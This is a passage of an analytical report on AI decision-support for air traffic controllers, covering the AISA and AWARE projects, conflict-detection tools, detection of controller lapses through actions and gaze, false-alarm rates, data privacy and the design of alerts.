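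The delay before a warning can be almost twice the processing time. If an aircraft passes its cleared level just after one snapshot, the system has to finish processing that snapshot before it can start on the next. With a processing time of 5 seconds, the warning could come up to 10 seconds late, and with 24 seconds, up to 48. In the previous section's example, noticing the non-compliance at once gave up to a minute more warning than the short-term conflict alert. A system as slow as the laptop version could lose most of that minute, and it would be slowest in heavy traffic, when the controller most needs help.

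### What it could not see

When a pilot first calls on a sector's frequency, the controller accepts the flight by marking its label on the display. If two flights have similar callsigns, she may mark the wrong one. Samardžić and colleagues state that AISA could not identify this error. It could report which flight had made its first call, but the controller would have to notice that she had accepted a different one. AISA still scored 533 out of 533 on this item because the test checked only whether it reported the call.

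Samardžić and colleagues list the conflict module's inputs as each aircraft's position, heading, altitude, speed and vertical rate, but not its cleared level. These inputs don't distinguish a climbing aircraft that will level off 1,000 feet below another from one that will climb through the other's level. Schrefl and colleagues also listed weather data and letters of agreement, the written arrangements between sectors, as things to add.

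Speech recognition on the radio could fill some of these gaps. It could compare the callsign in the first call with the label the controller marked, carry out the readback check suggested in the previous section, and compare the level the controller spoke with the one she entered.

CORDIS mentions voice communication as a possible further development after AWARE, the project that followed AISA. *A Cloud-Native Lakehouse Architecture for Using Knowledge Graphs in Aeronautical Information Management* (Ahmad and Schuetz, 2025), which is part of the AWARE work, includes voice transcripts among the possible inputs, but its experiments did not use them.

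Recognition errors would give controllers extra work. If the software misheard one flight level in a hundred, it would produce about two false mismatches over 100 level clearances, because the controller and the pilot each say the level once. The controller would have to check each mismatch, probably by asking the pilot to repeat the level.

### A scale of machine awareness

The AISA team also assessed how aware the system itself was. They used a scale that Axel Jantsch and Kalle Tammemäe published in 2014 for artificial systems with very limited resources. The scale starts from seven conditions. A system has to interpret its measurements meaningfully, do so robustly, judge whether the values are desirable, and react appropriately. It also has to keep a history of the values, assess how well it meets its goals, and track whether its performance is getting better or worse.

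The six levels combine these conditions with further requirements. Radišić and colleagues point out that even a simple feedback controller, such as one that holds a machine at a set speed, could qualify for Level 1. The table simplifies the requirements and lists the evidence that Tukarić and colleagues offered for AISA.

| Level | Main requirement | Evidence offered for AISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same input always produces the same output, and the first four conditions hold | The software is deterministic; its input checks catch only some errors |
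| 1 | The system reduces the gap between actual and target values | It reports the gap, and the controller closes it |
| 2 | It monitors itself as well as its surroundings, and acts on goals for both | It checks the conflict module's inputs and outputs |
| 3 | It keeps a history of values and of its own performance | It stores every snapshot and every conclusion |
| 4 | It simulates the effects of possible actions and can search for the best | The learned modules could run again with altered values |
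| 5 | It distinguishes itself, its surroundings and a peer group with goals of its own | It stores exit levels agreed with neighbouring control providers |

Tukarić and colleagues conclude that AISA is "conditionally" at Level 5, the highest, provided that its input checks are improved. The checks do not yet guarantee a robust interpretation of the data. But robustness is already required at Level 0, and every higher level builds on it, so on a strict reading AISA would not have reached even Level 0.

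The verdict also depends on some generous choices. At each level, Tukarić and colleagues rate the whole system by its best-performing component. They defend this by arguing that specialised parts are common in both biology and technology. That seems fair for listing what a system can do, but a controller who relies on the system also depends on its worst component. The researchers acknowledge that the system did not run in real time, that its parts were not fully integrated, and that drawing the system's boundary elsewhere could change the result.

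The scale shows very little about how useful a system is to a team. AISA qualified for Level 5 because it had data on agreements with neighbouring providers, but it had no direct record of what the controller in its own sector had noticed or was planning, which matters much more to a teammate. At Level 1, the system's grade depends on work the controller does. The scale also doesn't measure how many conflicts the system misses or how late its warnings arrive. The short-term conflict alert, which controllers rely on every day, would probably rank near the bottom. The exercise's one practical benefit was to show that the input checks needed attention first.

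### AWARE's new architecture

AWARE began in June 2024. In its first year, the developers revised AISA's architecture and connected the system to Polaris, an actual air traffic management system, as its main source of data. They also adapted the architecture to accept the gaze and workstation data. CORDIS argues that working with an actual system offers a more direct path to operational use. The developers still used simulated traffic to develop the modules.

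A single large graph becomes slow as data accumulate, so Ahmad and Schuetz store incoming messages in their original form, indexed by time, place and topic, and build a small graph only when a task needs one. A pilot briefing for a flight from Munich to Vienna, for example, doesn't need anything about Spanish airspace.

Ahmad and Schuetz tested the design on about 160,000 synthetic messages. It loaded them and built the graph in roughly 650 seconds, while a conventional program that built one large graph took at least 2,500 seconds. But the new design ran on eight machines with a total of 56 virtual processors, and the conventional program ran on one machine with eight virtual processors. They found that the conventional program left part of its machine idle, so the design probably accounts for some of the difference in speed.

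The researchers call the test a laboratory exercise. The messages were about things such as airports, routes and navigation aids, so the results don't show how quickly the system could update the positions of moving aircraft.

### A tool that finds and resolves conflicts

CORDIS lists a project report on four support tools for controllers. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) names four functions that are probably these tools: coordination, transfer, quality of service, and conflict detection and resolution. The paper describes the conflict tool, which does not use AI, although the assistant around it does. AWARE uses fixed calculations on flight paths that Polaris predicts, where AISA used a learned module.

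For each pair of aircraft, the tool looks up to 15 minutes ahead and finds the closest approach. It has to combine horizontal and vertical distance in one number, and does so by counting 1,000 feet as 5 miles:

combined separation = horizontal distance in miles + vertical distance in feet × (5 ÷ 1,000)

Two aircraft that pass 2.5 miles apart at the same level score 2.5. Two that cross with one 500 feet directly above the other also score 2.5, because the conversion counts 500 feet of height as 2.5 miles. Their straight-line distance is only 0.08 miles. Without the conversion, even a safe crossing with 1,000 feet of vertical separation would score as closer than the pair at the same level.

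The tool reports a conflict if a pair will lose separation. If the aircraft will be too close in height but between 5 and 10 miles apart horizontally, it reports a "situation of interest", because controllers also like to know about pairs that come close to the limit. The level crossing pair from the first section would be a conflict at 2.8 miles, and a situation of interest if a headwind increased the gap to 5.4 miles.

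The search for a solution starts 10 minutes before the closest approach. At first the tool tries changes that also help the flight, such as an early climb to its planned cruising level or a direct route to a later waypoint. Within 5 minutes of the closest approach, it also tries level changes of 1,000 or 2,000 feet, and within 3 minutes, stopping a climb or descent or delaying its start. It tests each solution against the other traffic as if the aircraft began the manoeuvre at once, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and counts it as conflict-free only if it passes all three tests. This is a sensible precaution, since an aircraft at 480 knots covers 4 miles in 30 seconds.

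The tool then ranks the solutions, first by safety, which includes how much further work each would give the controller, and then by their effect on the flight. It also records why it rejected the others, so that the assistant can explain the choice.

Pérez-Castán and colleagues tried the tool on flights over Switzerland from 4 July 2025, changing some entry times to create conflicts. It checked all 45 pairs among 10 aircraft in under a second on a modest desktop computer, and took another one or two seconds to find and rank solutions for a conflict.

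In the worked example, aircraft A is cruising at flight level 370 and aircraft B is descending to the same level from 390. They will pass about 1.5 miles apart in two minutes. A can't climb because aircraft C is cruising at 380. Lower levels for B lead to conflicts with other traffic, a direct route brings it into conflict with C, and stopping its descent at 380 would put it at C's level. The only solutions left are to send A direct to its second or third waypoint. The tool ranks the second waypoint higher because it changes the route less.

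The case shows that the logic works, but the situation would be awkward in practice. The aircraft would lose separation before their closest approach, so the short-term conflict alert should already have gone off. Both waypoints are in the next sector, so the controller would have less than two minutes to coordinate the change with a colleague there. The tool would be more useful if it found a solution 10 minutes ahead, which the case doesn't test.

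Pérez-Castán and colleagues leave the rates of missed and false alerts to later work, so a comparison with AISA's 70 percent isn't yet possible. They expect these rates to depend mainly on how well Polaris predicts the flight paths. Replacing the learned module with arithmetic makes the calculation easier to check, but the aircraft's future positions remain uncertain. Nine controllers from providers in several countries took part in a trial at the Malmö control centre in November 2025. In interviews afterwards, they said aircraft often deviate from their predicted paths because of wind and speed restrictions.

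The interviews also showed that the tool lacks information about how controllers work. En-route controllers often resolve conflicts by turning an aircraft onto a heading or changing its speed, and the tool can propose neither. Required separation differs between neighbouring sectors, ranging from 3 to 20 miles. Some sectors also have informal, unwritten arrangements for handing over traffic. A knowledge graph built from official data would lack these arrangements, so its designers would have to learn them from the controllers in each unit.

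## Detecting that a controller has lost situational awareness

An AI can work out what needs doing from a description of the traffic. To decide whether the controller needs help, it must also estimate what she has noticed and understood, which no instrument measures directly. Researchers can pause a simulation and ask her, but they can't do that while she is separating real aircraft. During live work, software can compare what the traffic requires with what she has done, and with where her attention seems to be. Either comparison can miss a lapse or report one that never happened.

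### Missing and late actions

If the software calculates that an aircraft is due for transfer to the next sector, but the controller hasn't transferred it by the time it reaches the boundary, she may have forgotten it. The software can collect this kind of evidence without cameras or sensors, because her workstation already records the clearances and transfers she enters.

But the evidence comes late. In the earlier example, an aircraft climbed past its cleared level of 340 towards another at 350, three minutes before the two would come within 5 miles of each other. If the software gives the controller 30 seconds to react, it will detect a possible lapse with two and a half minutes left, only 30 seconds before the short-term conflict alert would go off. A shorter wait would give more warning, but the software would more often interrupt a controller who was still working out what to say.

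Some lapses don't lead to a missed action for a long time. If a controller forgets a cruising aircraft, no action is overdue until the aircraft needs an instruction, perhaps ten minutes later. She can also do the right thing by accident. She might give a flight a direct route to save fuel, which also happens to separate it from another aircraft whose path she never checked.

The software can also wrongly flag a controller who is fully aware of the situation. She may have spoken a clearance but not yet entered it, be on the telephone arranging a late transfer, or be waiting on purpose. If two aircraft are likely to pass 4.5 miles apart in ten minutes, it can make sense to watch them for a while, because the wind may widen the gap and an early turn would then add distance unnecessarily.

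Samardžić and colleagues ran into this problem in their AISA research. When a restricted military area reopened, controllers could offer flights a shorter route through it. The researchers found it hard to tell when a controller should have offered the route and hadn't, so they left missed offers out of the controllers' scores.

### AISA's first experiment

AISA's first experiment compared what controllers missed with what the software missed in the same traffic. Researchers from the University of Zagreb and their colleagues tested the scenarios with three controllers at Skyguide's Zurich centre, then ran the experiment with 20 licensed en-route controllers. Each participant completed a training run, a light-traffic run and four main exercises in random order. There was no planning controller, so the executive controller did both jobs and could not coordinate with neighbouring sectors. Two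 people played the pilots, and two expert controllers helped participants with the simulator. The researchers recorded eye movements and heart rate throughout the main exercises.

Each main exercise included something unusual:

- **Crossing traffic (15 minutes, 24 aircraft):** There were several conflicts, one of them among three aircraft. A pilot also flew past a cleared level. This caused no conflict, so no alarm in the simulator could reveal it.
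- **High traffic (15 minutes, 27 aircraft):** A faster aircraft was following a slower one, and the pilot ignored the first speed instruction. Some controllers solved the problem without using speed, so this non-compliance did not occur in every run.
- **Military areas (23 minutes, 32 aircraft):** Two restricted areas opened and closed alternately. Controllers had to send traffic around the active one.
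- **Short exercise (5 minutes, 19 aircraft):** Many aircraft needed new levels, and pilots did not descend when first told to. This would have led to a conflict, but the exercise ended before it happened.

Samardžić and colleagues randomly chose 20 of the 80 main exercises to analyse: six of each of the three longer kinds and two short ones. They used five indicators, each with one rule for detecting a lapse by the controller and another for detecting a lapse by the AI. An expert agreed to the 30-second limit for correcting non-compliance.

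| Task | What counted as a controller's lapse | What counted as an AI lapse | Controllers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React to non-compliance | No correction within 30 seconds | No message when the aircraft deviates | 18 of 458 (3.9%) | 0 of 458 |
| Hand over aircraft | Aircraft not transferred, or not cleared to its exit level, before the boundary | No transfer message two minutes before the boundary, or no warning of a missed exit level | 4 of 307 (1.3%) | 0 of 307 |
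| Accept flights | Label not marked within 30 seconds of the first call | No message that the aircraft has called | 4 of 533 (0.8%) | 0 of 533 |
| Manage restricted airspace | An aircraft enters an active area | No message about a route that crosses an active area, or about a route that has become available | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 0 of 120 |
| Deal with conflicts | The short-term conflict alert goes off | The software does not recognise the conflict | 16 of 78 (20.5%) | 10 of 78 (12.8%) |
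| **Total** | | | **43 of 1,496 (2.9%)** | **10 of 1,496 (0.7%)** |

Samardžić and colleagues conclude that the software could identify every lapse by the controllers, but the totals for conflicts don't establish this. Controllers missed 16 conflicts and the software missed 10, but the paper does not report how many of these were the same. The software would have caught only 6 of the controllers' 16 misses if all 10 of its own were among them, and about 14 if the misses were unrelated. Software that fails on the same difficult cases as the controller is much less useful than its own error rate suggests.

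CORDIS quotes Tomislav Radišić, AISA's coordinator, as saying that the system had no lapses in situational awareness. This is hard to reconcile with the 10 conflicts, unless the conflict module is considered separate from the system that uses it.

### Problems with the comparison

To avoid a lapse, a controller had to act, while the AI only had to issue a message. A controller who noticed a speed deviation but dealt with a conflict first would have a lapse recorded after 30 seconds. The software never had to choose between tasks. For handover, the software had to report an aircraft two minutes before the boundary, but the controller could transfer it at any time before the boundary. During those two minutes, the software could list an aircraft as "due" while the controller had good reason to wait.

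The AI's perfect scores also mean little because its rules were so close to the definitions of the events. The scoring did not penalise unnecessary messages either, so a program that continually reported every aircraft as due for transfer would have scored 307 out of 307.

The 20 exercises contained about 536 aircraft, so the 533 occasions for accepting flights probably represent roughly one call per aircraft. But 458 cases of non-compliance would be 23 per exercise, far more than the researchers planted, so this figure probably includes many checks on aircraft that were complying. If so, controllers missed a much larger share of the real deviations than 3.9 percent.

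The unfamiliar simulator probably made lapses more likely, and it lacked some of the alarms that controllers have at work. Samardžić and colleagues suggest that reliance on those alarms may explain why controllers missed so many deviations, and they warn against comparing the results with operational performance.

Samardžić and colleagues also report statistics that don't match. They used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the average scores of groups differ by more than chance would explain. For the first indicator, presumably non-compliance, they report F(1,38) = 4.098 and p = 0.013. With those degrees of freedom, 4.098 is the critical value for p = 0.05, and a p-value of 0.013 would need an F of about 6.8. Spreadsheet programs often print the critical value next to F and the p-value, so someone may have copied it in place of F. The p-value may still be correct.

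For all five indicators together, the paper gives F(1,198) = 4.074 and p = 0.045, which are consistent with each other. But the test treats 200 scores as independent, although each exercise supplied ten of them, so the p-value overstates the evidence for an overall difference. The difference on conflicts, 10 misses against 16, could easily be due to chance.

The table also leaves out false conflicts, which may explain why the module's overall accuracy was only 70 percent. Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *Deliverable 5.2*, AISA's report on human and machine awareness, found that both the controllers and the software reported conflicts that did not exist. Suppose, for illustration, that the accuracy test had 78 pairs in conflict and 78 that were not, and that the module found 68 of the real conflicts. With an overall accuracy of 70 percent, it would also have reported conflicts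 for about 37 of the other pairs, so more than a third of the conflicts it reported would be false.

A controller who rightly ignores a false conflict looks the same to the AI system as one who has missed a real conflict. Any false conflict can therefore lead the system to report wrongly that the controller has lost situational awareness.

Häusler Hermann and colleagues also compared controllers with the software by asking the controllers questions about the traffic, a method that does not depend on whether the controllers acted. The controllers and the software agreed only partly about conflicts, and the software was better at monitoring unexpected events such as non-compliance. These results support the general pattern in the table, and I would give them more weight than the perfect scores.

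### Where the controller looks

Where a controller looks can give earlier evidence of lost awareness than what she does. If she has not looked at two converging aircraft for several minutes, that is reason for concern even before any instruction is overdue. An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate which part of the screen she is looking at. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, list the measures that researchers use with pilots, including the share of time spent on each display, the time since the last look at it, and whether the pilot looked after a particular event. For a controller, the event might be an aircraft passing flight level 340.

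AISA's gaze results show why these measures are hard to interpret. Häusler Hermann and colleagues found that controllers with good situational awareness fixed their gaze less on aircraft or conflicts than those with degraded awareness, and were better at filtering out information that was not critical. A detector that treated a long look at a conflict as a sign of good awareness could therefore be wrong. Perhaps skilled controllers take in what they need quickly and move on. Mumaw and Billman mention similar suggestions about expert pilots. But a controller may also stare at a conflict because she is struggling with it, or because she is looking for a function in an unfamiliar simulator. A detector also can't identify from a difference between groups which individual controller has lost awareness at a given moment.

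A person can look at information on a display without understanding it. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment in which researchers put a Boeing 747-400 simulator into a mode that would stop the aircraft from descending at the planned point. Only 4 of 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was set in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode on the display but did nothing about it. They may not have noticed which mode it was, or they may not have understood what it would do, and eye tracking can't distinguish between the two.

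A person's mind can also wander while their eyes stay on the screen, or their attention can shift to a voice on the radio. People can also notice some changes at the edge of their vision without looking straight at them. Mumaw and Billman still consider the absence of a look useful evidence, because a pilot who never looks at information is unlikely to be aware of it. This is a little less true of controllers, who learn a lot by listening. A controller may know from a pilot's call, without checking the aircraft's label, that it is levelling off.

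Li and Li, in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, recorded the eye movements of 26 participants in a simulated control task to try to distinguish three ways of missing a visual warning: not looking at it (108 cases), looking without seeing it (109 cases), and seeing it but misinterpreting it (95 cases). Their best model distinguished these failures and correct detection with 74 percent accuracy. It was particularly good at recognising the first two failures.

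The models were less reliable at recognising misinterpretation and correct detection. This would be expected if gaze is better evidence of perception than of comprehension, since people may look at a warning in much the same way whether they misread it or understand it. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* also reports distinct gaze patterns in 26 people for warnings they did not perceive, perceived without awareness, or perceived with awareness. The two papers have the same sample size and similar categories, which suggests that they may share data and so may not independently support each other.

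Software can also detect a missed warning more easily than a missed traffic conflict. A warning appears at a known time and place, so the software can check whether the controller looked at it. A developing conflict appears as two ordinary labels that may be far apart, and the controller has to connect them.

### Heart rate, speech and brain activity

Other sensors measure the controller's general state. Heart rate may rise under stress, and speech may change as work becomes harder. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. At best, these signals show that she is more likely to forget an aircraft, but they don't show which one she has forgotten.

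SESAR 3 JU's *Operational Services and Environment Description (OSED)* (2024), written for the CODA project, distinguishes situational awareness from workload, stress, vigilance and mental fatigue. It treats situational awareness as a cognitive function, and reviews methods of assessing operators under the other four conditions. A detector needs to make the same distinction. A controller can be busy and stressed and still have an excellent picture of the traffic, or be relaxed because she has not noticed a problem.

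The more recent DIALOG project combines speech, physiological signals and gaze to estimate controllers' workload. CORDIS's *Deciphering Intents of Air traffic controllers, workLOad assessment and Gaze analysis*, which covers the year to August 2025, reports that researchers trained models on recordings of licensed controllers. The results were promising in "subject-dependent" scenarios, where the models had already learned from data on the people they assessed. CORDIS gives no accuracy or sample size, and says the models need further work to generalise across operating conditions.

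Tests on new people matter because individuals differ. Suppose one controller's heart rate is 60 beats a minute when she is calm and 75 when she is overloaded, while a colleague's is 80 when he is calm. A model trained on her data might take 70 as the limit and classify him as overloaded even when he is calm. If researchers put some recordings of each person in the training data and others in the test data, the model can learn each person's patterns and score well. A harder test is to train the model on all the controllers except one and then test it on that one. Li and Li's abstract gives one overall accuracy and no separate result for unfamiliar people.

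A provider could instead calibrate the system for each controller. AWARE plans to collect baseline values from controllers in simulations, according to CORDIS. That would deal with stable differences between people, but a baseline from a quiet simulator run may not fit a night shift or a storm. In *Eyes in the sky* (2024), the British provider NATS says its own eye-tracking project needs more data to account for traffic, weather, lighting, experience and individual controlling technique.

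### How AWARE infers intent and lapses

AWARE's artificial situational awareness system identifies the tasks that the traffic requires. The assistant then compares these with where the controller is looking and what she is doing at her workstation, according to the Zurich University of Applied Sciences' account of the project, *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness (AWARE)*. The comparison suggests which task she is working on and reveals tasks she may have overlooked.

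In a hypothetical case, the system has three tasks on its list: the eastbound aircraft has climbed past flight level 340, a flight in the north needs a route around a storm, and a third aircraft will be due for transfer in four minutes. The controller has looked mainly at the northern flight for the last 20 seconds and has opened its route on her screen, so the system infers that she is working on the reroute. The transfer is not a concern because it can wait. But if she has not looked at the eastbound aircraft since it passed 340, the system has grounds to suspect that she has missed it. If she has looked back and forth between that aircraft and the one at 350, she is more likely to be preparing an instruction.

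This would help the software tell deliberate delays from lapses. A controller who is waiting for a gap to widen will probably check the two aircraft from time to time, while one who has forgotten them will not. This sign isn't conclusive, since a controller could decide to wait five minutes and then forget to look again. Her earlier looks would then make the software slower to flag the lapse.

According to ZHAW, AWARE is meant to identify problems ranging from attending to the wrong things, through degraded awareness, to being completely out of the loop. These would probably need different evidence. A controller who attends to the wrong things may spend her time on aircraft that don't need her attention. One who is out of the loop may hardly scan the traffic or use her workstation, but a controller with little traffic might behave in much the same way.

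The inference also depends on the AI's own list of tasks being right. If the AI misses a conflict that the controller has seen, she may look repeatedly at two aircraft that need no attention according to the list. The system may classify this as poor selection and wrongly infer a lapse. A sensible precaution would be for the system to recheck a pair of aircraft when she looks at them for no apparent reason, in case it has missed something.

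The *AWARE* project is due to end in November 2026, according to the University of Linz's page on it. CORDIS lists separate project reports on the intent method and on tracking attention. At an open day in Iceland, the team presented its attention-tracking tools and its simulations with controllers to more than fifty participants. The University of Zagreb's account of the event gives no error rates. Until they are available, the method is best treated as a plausible design whose accuracy is unknown.

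### Why most alarms could be false

Even an apparently accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when lapses are rare. AISA's table gives 43 lapses by controllers in 1,496 occasions, or 2.9 percent. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of lapses (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent on 90 percent of the other occasions (its specificity). It would catch about 39 of the 43 lapses. But it would also wrongly flag 10 percent of the other 1,453 occasions, which is about 145. The share of its alarms that were right would be

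(0.9 × 43) ÷ (0.9 × 43 + 0.1 × 1,453) = 38.7 ÷ 184 = 21%.

Nearly four out of five alarms would be false. If each of the 20 exercises ran its full length, they lasted about five and a half hours in total, so a controller would get a false alarm every two or three minutes.

For more than half of the alarms to be right, there must be fewer than 38.7 false ones, which requires a specificity above 97.3 percent. For nine out of ten to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.7 percent. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90 percent and also shows the results if lapses were ten times rarer. That lower rate may be closer to live work, because AISA's researchers planted problems and used an unfamiliar simulator.

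| Specificity | False alarms in 1,496 occasions | Alarms that are right, at AISA's lapse rate | Alarms that are right, if lapses are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 145 | 21% | 3% |
| 95% | 73 | 35% | 5% |
| 98% | 29 | 57% | 11% |
| 99% | 15 | 73% | 21% |
| 99.7% | 4 | 90% | 46% |

Li and Li's 74 percent accuracy comes from data in which failures were common, about 12 per participant, so it is a poor guide to how many alarms would be right in normal work.

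How often the detector makes a decision matters as well. If it checked each of 15 aircraft every 5 seconds, it would make 10,800 checks an hour. Even with a specificity of 99.9 percent per check, it would produce about 11 false alarms an hour. (Successive errors would tend to concern the same aircraft, so a designer could merge many of them into one alarm.)

A better approach is for the software to look first for overdue actions, and only then use gaze to judge whether the controller has forgotten them or is waiting on purpose. If half of the overdue actions were real lapses, the same detector, with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, would be right in 90 percent of its alarms, because it would no longer be examining hundreds of occasions when nothing was wrong.

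To achieve this improvement, the software has to wait until an action is overdue, so it loses the early warning that made gaze attractive. The improvement also depends on gaze distinguishing forgetting from waiting with 90 percent accuracy, which none of the studies above has shown. A designer might accept more false alarms when an aircraft has left its cleared level near other traffic, and require stronger evidence before flagging a late transfer. How the system should respond to a suspected loss of awareness, and how noticeably, is a separate design question.

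### Who sees the data

To detect lapses, an employer has to record where controllers look, what they do and perhaps their heart rates. NATS hopes to run live trials of eye tracking with volunteer controllers. Participation is easier to keep voluntary in a trial than in daily operations, where a controller who refuses might lose the assistant's support or have to explain the refusal to a manager.

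The data would also have other uses. NATS wants to learn what puts controllers under strain so it can decide on investments such as further training. EU rules already require providers to deal with controllers' stress and fatigue as part of their safety management, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. A provider could reasonably want the same recordings for that purpose, but controllers who agreed to a live assistant have not necessarily agreed to have their fitness for work assessed.

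The false alarms make this more serious, because with the detector in the first calculation, nearly four out of five entries in a log of suspected lapses would be wrong. A controller who often waits on purpose could collect more entries than a less skilled colleague, so judging anyone's performance from such a log would be unfair. One safeguard would be to use each suspicion only at the workstation and then delete it, though investigators might want the record after an incident. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, is a partner in AWARE, so controllers' representatives can raise these questions before a provider installs the system.

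## Informing and warning the controller

When the software detects signs that a controller may have missed something, it needs a way to alert her. Any message takes some of the attention she needs for the traffic, so a badly timed one can cause a new lapse. Designers have to decide what the AI passes on, when, through which sense, how insistently and with how much explanation.

### What to pass on

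Routine sharing tells the controller which aircraft the AI is checking, what data it lacks, which flights will soon be due for transfer and what the AI plans to do next. Most of this can wait until she chooses to look. A warning concerns something that needs action soon and that she seems to have missed. It has to reach her while she is busy with something else, so the AI should send one only when waiting would do more harm than interrupting her.

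The counts from AISA's first experiment show what would happen if an AI announced everything. In the 20 exercises analysed, the software reported 307 handovers and 533 first calls. If it had spoken each report aloud, controllers would have heard one about every 23 seconds, not counting any messages about conflicts. Controllers missed only 8 of these 840 items, so about 99% of the messages would have been about something they were already handling.

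A filter for relevant and critical items still has to be developed, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's interview about AISA's results. Comparing due tasks with the controller's actions, which can reveal lapses, could also serve as this filter. A flight due for transfer in two minutes would stay on a list the controller can consult, while a flight that reached the boundary without a transfer would trigger a message.

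The message should probably describe the aircraft rather than the controller. She can check "Cleared 340, at 345" at a glance. "You have not noticed this aircraft" depends on an uncertain estimate of her attention and would annoy her whenever it was wrong.

### AISA's second experiment

AISA's second experiment tested what controllers do with such information. At Skyguide, Häusler Hermann and colleagues compared how licensed controllers in the executive role handled simulated traffic with and without input from the AI. These controllers were a different group from the 20 in the first experiment, according to ZHAW's *Improving airspace surveillance with human-machine teams*.

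During the simulation, the researchers asked the controllers about different aspects of the traffic and shortly afterwards gave them the software's answers to the same questions. For example, a researcher might ask whether any aircraft were in conflict, and a message would then name the pair that the software had found. The messages were spoken recordings, and the researchers had chosen when to play them. The experiment therefore tested how controllers respond to the information, but not whether the software could choose the right moment to give it.

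With the AI's input, controllers detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster. This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI's picture of the traffic can help a controller, but it is weak. Häusler Hermann and colleagues warn that their results are limited because they used an early version of the system with an inadequate interface. The questions may also have helped, because a controller who has just had to say whether two aircraft are in conflict will look at them, whatever the AI answers. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, a small Delft experiment, questions alone seemed to make a later takeover from automation less taxing.

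The main problem was the spoken messages, which Häusler Hermann and colleagues judged inadequate because they distracted controllers and added to their workload. Radišić told CORDIS that controllers generally disliked the messages because they expect only pilots to talk to them, and that some found the information came too early.

Half of the participants were still willing to trust future AI-based tools. About a third were neutral, and a fifth were negative about having AI in their tools. If this group was about as large as the first, a fifth would be only about four people. The question was also about future tools, so the answers are weak evidence of whether these controllers would have relied on AISA. Given how often its conflict module was wrong, it isn't clear that they should have.

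### Better judgement or less confidence

Controllers who heard the machine's answers tended to rate their own situational awareness somewhat lower. ZHAW takes this as a sign that the set-up improved their monitoring, but the ratings alone don't show that. A lower rating can mean that a controller has become better at judging her own awareness or that she has lost justified confidence in it.

Suppose two controllers each rate their awareness at 9 out of 10 without the machine and 7 out of 10 with it. The first answers 7 of 10 questions about the traffic correctly, so her rating with the machine is more accurate. The second answers 9 of 10 correctly, so her rating without it was more accurate. Both controllers' ratings fall by two points, so to distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to compare each person's ratings with her answers and check whether the ratings fell most where the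 machine had exposed a real mistake.

There is some reason to expect the software to improve the controller's picture of the traffic. Ruth Häusler of the ZHAW team points out that people form a picture from a few inputs, while the software goes through all the data. A controller who hears about a deviation she had not seen learns that her picture was less complete than she thought. But the software also missed conflicts and reported false ones. If it reports a conflict that doesn't exist, a controller who had correctly judged the pair of aircraft to be safe may start to doubt herself.

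The controller's response matters more than the rating. If she is less sure of her picture, she may scan the traffic more carefully, or she may leave the judgement to the machine. Häusler considers it an advantage that software can correct controllers without the inhibitions a human colleague might have, and it is one when the software is right. But a colleague who is unsure usually sounds unsure, while a recording has the same tone for a doubtful prediction as for a certain fact. An AI that corrects controllers should therefore show how reliable each correction is.

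### When to tell her

An early message leaves the controller more options, including some with no penalty for the flight. But Häusler Hermann and colleagues found that looking far ahead, although useful for optimising traffic, conflicts with controllers' need to prioritise. A controller who has three things to do in the next minute doesn't benefit from hearing about a fourth that can wait ten minutes.

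Early predictions are also less reliable. If the forecast of an aircraft's speed is wrong by 10 knots, its predicted position will be off by 2.5 miles after 15 minutes, 1.3 miles after 8 and 0.7 miles after 4. An error of 2.5 miles is half the required separation, enough to make many safe crossings look like conflicts. Hungarian controllers who tried another warning system, described below, wanted medium-term conflict alerts to appear no more than eight minutes ahead, to avoid false alarms.

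A designer could combine these points by choosing where to display a predicted conflict according to how far ahead it is. AWARE's conflict tool predicts conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead. Those more than eight minutes away could go on a list, for a controller who has time to look for efficient solutions, and move to the radar display if they are still predicted at eight minutes. CORDIS's summary of AISA recommends much the same division, with warnings for important time-critical matters and a more passive display for the rest. The AISA team did not test such a list. A busy controller may never read it, so nothing should remain only on the list once it becomes urgent.

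The right moment for a reminder also varies between controllers. ZHAW reports that some controllers in the experiments collected several pieces of information about a conflict and then gave pilots their instructions together, while others gave instructions promptly and adjusted them more often. Both groups kept the traffic safe. A reminder after 20 seconds might interrupt the first group while they are still planning and come too late to help the second.

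### Sound or sight

Sound has the advantage of reaching a controller wherever she is looking, but she already uses her hearing for the radio. The SESAR Joint Undertaking attributes some controllers' difficulties with AISA to the combined load of pilots' calls and the AI's messages. A spoken message can also mask a readback. If a recorded message about one aircraft plays while the pilot of another reads back "350" instead of "340", it could cause the controller to miss the mistake, which is the kind of error the AI is meant to catch.

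The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reached a similar conclusion with a more ambitious system, a "digital controller" program that instructs some of the aircraft in a sector while a human controls the others. In *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues presented three designs for the interface between the program and the human controller to ten air traffic management experts at a workshop: one based on flight strips, one on a separate display, and one mainly on speech. The researchers then dropped the speech design because sounds disturbed controllers' concentration.

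Participants in their later tests still found a short signal tone useful for drawing attention. A tone lasts a fraction of a second and contains no words that the controller has to separate from a pilot's. It can prompt her to look at the screen, which can show what needs her attention.

### How insistent a cue should be

Most current alerts take only one form, so they are either easy to overlook or too intrusive. DLR and the Hungarian air traffic control provider HungaroControl built a system whose alerts start out subtle and become more noticeable only if the controller doesn't look. Ohneiser, Gürlük and colleagues describe it in *Please have a Look here* (2019).

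An infrared eye tracker below a 40-inch screen estimates where the controller is looking. Other software lists events that need her attention, such as handovers and predicted conflicts, and ranks them by urgency and importance. If she hasn't looked at the aircraft concerned within a set time, the system moves through three levels:

1. a rectangular frame around the aircraft's label
2. the frame plus a semi-transparent circle of light around the aircraft
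3. the same with a coloured, glowing ring around the circle

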